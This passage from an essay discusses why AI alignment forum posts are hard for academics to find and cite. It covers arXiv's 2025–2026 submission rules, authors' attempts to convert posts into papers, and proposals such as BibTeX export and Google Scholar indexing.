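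The objection is fair for some of the post's examples, but not for debate, where the older research addressed nearly the same problem. Still, a quick keyword search may have missed that research, because academic researchers wrote about "argumentation" and "dialogue games" while alignment researchers wrote about "debate" and "scalable oversight". The same difference in vocabulary makes forum posts hard for academics to find, and it lets two groups work on similar ideas for years without using each other's work.

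## Copying posts to arXiv, and other proposals for making them citable

In 2022 Jan Brauner, an AI researcher, urged LessWrong authors to put their more paper-like posts on arXiv, where academics would be more likely to find them. Several people who had tried it replied with mixed reports. arXiv has since tightened its rules, mainly to cope with the large number of AI-written papers, and some of the 2022 advice no longer works.

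### The argument for arXiv copies

Brauner's main argument was that an arXiv copy can reach people who never visit the forums, because Google Scholar indexes arXiv and various newsletters and recommendation tools pick up new papers there. The copy also builds up a visible citation count, which attracts more readers, some of whom cite it too.

A commenter who used to write evidence summaries for industry and government agreed, because those summaries almost always left out anything that wasn't in Google Scholar or publication repositories. Another commenter saw little point beyond status, since a search for an AI safety topic brings up the forums first and a web page is easier to read than a PDF. The two were probably thinking of different searches, since an ordinary web search finds forum posts well enough, but people reviewing the literature usually look elsewhere.

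Brauner also thought that machine-learning authors would find an arXiv paper easier to cite because it looks more credible in a reference list. Less confidently, Brauner suggested that a copy would protect the author's claim to the idea, since someone might otherwise build slightly on a forum post and present the whole thing as new. A dated post already proves who published first, so a copy helps mainly because reviewers are more likely to know the work and ask for a citation. A copy also falls clearly under ICLR's advice on citing work without peer review.

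A late arXiv copy can create a new credit problem by making an argument look more recent than it is. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI reached arXiv more than a year after he first published it, so readers who go by the arXiv date will misdate the argument unless the copy gives the original date. Copies also omit the comments. If Hubinger had put his 2019 maze post on arXiv, Shah's objection in the comments would have stayed on the forum.

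Brauner thought most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv. The suggested candidates for copying included Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" and an analysis of neural networks by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum.

### What arXiv requires now

Newcomers first need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who vouches that they belong to the research community. The endorser checks that the paper suits the subject area but doesn't have to check that it is correct. In 2022 an academic email address was often enough to skip this step, and Brauner recommended using one. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv stopped accepting an academic address as sufficient in January 2026. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, authors may still get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author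 submitted. A forum author with no earlier paper has to find an endorser.

The author then picks a subject class. Dan Hendrycks advised putting conceptual work in "Computers and Society" and technical work in machine learning, computer vision or language, rather than only in the general AI class. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, warned against adding extra classes, because moderators for each one will look at the paper.

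arXiv also prefers submissions in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use. According to its *Submission Guidelines*, it rejects PDFs made from LaTeX and requires the source files instead. *Policies for Format Requirements* also requires complete references and a list of authors, and it bans anonymous submissions. The ban could be awkward for pseudonymous forum writers such as janus and nostalgebraist. Requiring references is good for credit, since many posts have no references.

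Volunteer moderators then decide whether the work is original, scholarly and of interest to the field, but they don't give feedback. Authors can appeal, contrary to what one commenter told Brauner, although arXiv sometimes asks for a conventional journal to accept the paper first.

Some kinds of post don't qualify for arXiv, however well the author formats them. arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces, very short work and proposals for future research, according to its *Policies for specific content types*. This probably excludes the posts that most needed a citable version in the goal misgeneralization case, because Barnett's post on Keys and Chests and Hubinger's call for a demonstration both proposed experiments that somebody else might run.

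Conceptual work became harder to post on arXiv in October 2025. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported arXiv's complaint that many of the reviews it was getting were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Moderators could easily class Ngo's or Carlsmith's work as a position paper, since both mainly argue for a view. An author whose position paper has passed peer review already has a citable publication and needs arXiv much less.

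arXiv's latest change, in force since 1 October, limits each author to two new submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as Avasthi (2026) points out in a critique of the policy. Two failed attempts at converting the same post could use up a month's allowance.

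The limit hasn't yet reduced the total. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv also announced in May that it would ban authors for a year if they submitted AI output they had evidently not checked. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* explains that after the ban, each of their papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept it. Forum authors who use an AI tool to turn a post into a paper therefore risk a ban if they submit the result without checking it carefully.

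### What happened to authors who tried

Brauner had suggested that submitting a post that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour. Most authors who described converting their own posts spent far longer.

| Work | Effort to turn it into a paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law | About 100 hours, shared among several people | On arXiv; 7 citations in the first year and about 50 more by 2022 |
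| Report of a project to model AI risk, with Manheim | Perhaps a few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 | On arXiv; no indexed citations after about a year |
| Issa Rice and Manheim on why people study the foundations of AI agents | 89 logged hours for Rice, perhaps 20 to 60 for Manheim | On arXiv; no indexed citations after about a year |
| Nanda and Lieberum on grokking | A quick PDF, then about $200 for a LaTeX version | arXiv rejected both |
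| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Byrnes hired someone to write conversion scripts | arXiv rejected it; Byrnes put it on OSF, another repository |

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming for it. Garrabrant wrote a forum post about different ways this happens. Manheim then pushed for a paper that also covered the points where they disagreed, so the version people cite is quite different from the post.

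Rice guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, so the conversion took more than four times as long. Not all of that time went on formatting. Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the paper, but that the more scholarly style and the time spent on LaTeX margins had not. AI tools can now do much of the restyling and formatting, so conversion takes less work than it did in 2022. These tools are also a large part of why arXiv's moderators have so much to read.

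Nanda's case is the most discouraging. The post was about grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, learns to solve new ones. It was solid machine-learning research, structured much like a paper, and one arXiv moderator apparently had a good impression of the content. Commenters blamed the crude PDF for the first rejection. When arXiv rejected the LaTeX version as well, Nanda gave up for the time being and concluded that posting to arXiv was harder than it had seemed. arXiv gave no reason for the second rejection. Byrnes, who didn't get a reason either, wondered whether the problem was the single-column layout, the casual tone with its funny pictures, or the mix of disciplines.

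Authors can't estimate their odds of acceptance from these stories, because people commented when they had something to report and nobody listed every post that was submitted. The thread might look much the same whether arXiv accepted 90% of converted posts or 30%. The cases also predate the 2025 and 2026 rules.

The citation figures are no better evidence of what arXiv does for a post. The Goodhart paper had more material than the post and a subject that interests people in many fields, so people might have read it anyway. Manheim's other two papers were also on arXiv, and Google had found no citations of them. A fair test would compare similar posts with and without arXiv copies, but Google Scholar often misses citations of posts that aren't on arXiv.

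Hendrycks suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a post that took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go on arXiv. He added that moderators reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and that most people's first research project isn't good enough. Manheim was more permissive and thought arXiv was unlikely to object to an alignment post with, say, more than 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong.

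Neither rule predicts the results very well. Rice's post and its conversion took well under 300 hours in total, and arXiv accepted the paper. Manheim's rule relies on forum votes, but arXiv's moderators judge papers by other criteria. Still, Hendrycks also worried that a stream of half-finished ideas would annoy the moderators, and that worry is more pressing now that they are overwhelmed.

A paper accepted by arXiv can still have credit problems. Manheim put a paper about "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv and only later realised that Paul Christiano and others had already gone beyond it. He now thinks it should not be there. The paper had never been on the forum, where somebody might have told him about the earlier work.

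### Making the posts themselves easier to cite

Converting a post for arXiv takes its author many hours. Changing the forums' software would be a one-time job for their developers and would help with every post, including proposals that arXiv doesn't want.

The simplest change would be to add a button that produces a BibTeX entry for a post. BibTeX is the format LaTeX users store references in, and an entry contains the author, title, date and web address. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, already offers something similar. In January 2023 a forum user complained that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no such feature.

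A button like this would prevent mistakes such as giving the wrong year for Hubinger's maze post or listing "Alignment Forum" as an author, but it wouldn't make anyone more willing to cite a post.

Getting Google Scholar to index the posts is harder and would probably do more for their authors. The writer Gwern Branwen got a personal website indexed by adding a few metadata tags, which search engines read but browsers don't display. They include `citation_title`, `citation_author`, `citation_publication_date` and one that points to the full text. Gwern copied them from websites by another writer, Michael Nielsen, that were already in Google Scholar, and isn't sure which ones are necessary. Google Scholar also sometimes lists one work as several, and Gwern has to merge the entries.

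This may not work for a forum. Gwern's site has one main author, while LessWrong has thousands of people writing research reports, personal essays and much in between, often under pseudonyms. The forums could start with Alignment Forum posts, which are fewer and already go through some selection. If Google Scholar accepted them, it could also count citations that papers have already made, such as the ICML paper's citations of Mikulik and Barnett. Those citations would not automatically count toward an arXiv copy made today.

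A LessWrong developer commented under Brauner's post that a feature for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs had been nearly finished, and offered to complete it if enough people wanted it. Several people did, and Nanda was keen. Someone later asked for an update but got no answer in the thread. The feature would save some formatting time, but Hendrycks doubted that arXiv would accept automatic exports.

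### When a post deserves a citation

Authors can already cite a post as a web page, without waiting for better software. A student asked on LessWrong how to justify using its articles in a dissertation. One user answered that some posts are like preprints and others are like textbook chapters, news reports or company white papers, so the student should judge each one by its author and by how firmly it makes its claims. Another user had cited LessWrong as a blog, using a standard option in the reference manager Zotero.

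When an author cites a post to support a factual claim, it makes sense to judge the post rather than the site. A careful experiment by a known researcher is better support than a stranger's guess, even if both are on LessWrong. This judgment matters much less when the author is crediting an idea, since strangers can supply ideas too.

The fairest norm for credit is therefore to cite whoever supplied the idea, wherever it appeared. ECCV's wording comes close to this, while ICLR and ICML give authors more discretion. Reviewers can't do much to enforce this norm, because they would have to know the post themselves. Authors who learned the idea from an arXiv copy or a survey can cite that as well as the post.

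### Whether forum authors should write papers instead

In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described trying to persuade safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine-learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he heard three main excuses: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Krueger replied that they were missing people with valuable expertise, and suggested that funders make funding conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can follow.

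Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects researchers from competition because newcomers have to talk to them. Commenters found this implausible, since anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free. A simpler explanation is that writing papers is tedious. Krueger said he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

Some readers had seen the problem he described. One had shown forum articles to people who work in machine learning. They either had never heard of the writers and assumed there was a reason for that, or found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the articles were right. A researcher in mainstream machine learning said that LessWrong posts were often harder to understand than academic papers, even though researchers write papers with an eye to impressing reviewers. People who can't follow a post are unlikely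 to build on it or credit it.

In the best reply to Krueger, a researcher who works on alignment and neuroscience argued that getting results into a conference could cut the research some people do by half or more. Anyone able to write a good paper could instead write a blog post without forum jargon, which would take far less time and might reach just as many machine-learning researchers. This researcher had got to know neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them questions about their papers. Some of them said that nobody outside their own circle and the referees had ever read their papers so closely.

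That is a good defence of this researcher's own choice, but few people contact strangers so energetically. Another participant, who writes for both journals and forums, made this point and added that authors easily convince themselves they are making progress when a referee would quickly see that somebody had already done the work. Early-career researchers without a doctorate also need a record that employers can recognise.

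Others thought academia should copy the forums. A former neuroscientist argued that forum comments do the job of peer review faster, and in public rather than in private. Speed matters in AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Comments can also correct credit quickly, as they did when Arditi's team added the missing citation to its post on refusal. But that worked because Hendrycks saw the post and complained, and an academic who never visits LessWrong won't notice a missing citation there.

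The two main opponents in Krueger's thread agreed that posting a paper on arXiv without peer review was often a good compromise. It would give authors a citable paper for much less work. This is no longer possible for position papers in computer science, because arXiv now requires them to be peer-reviewed first.
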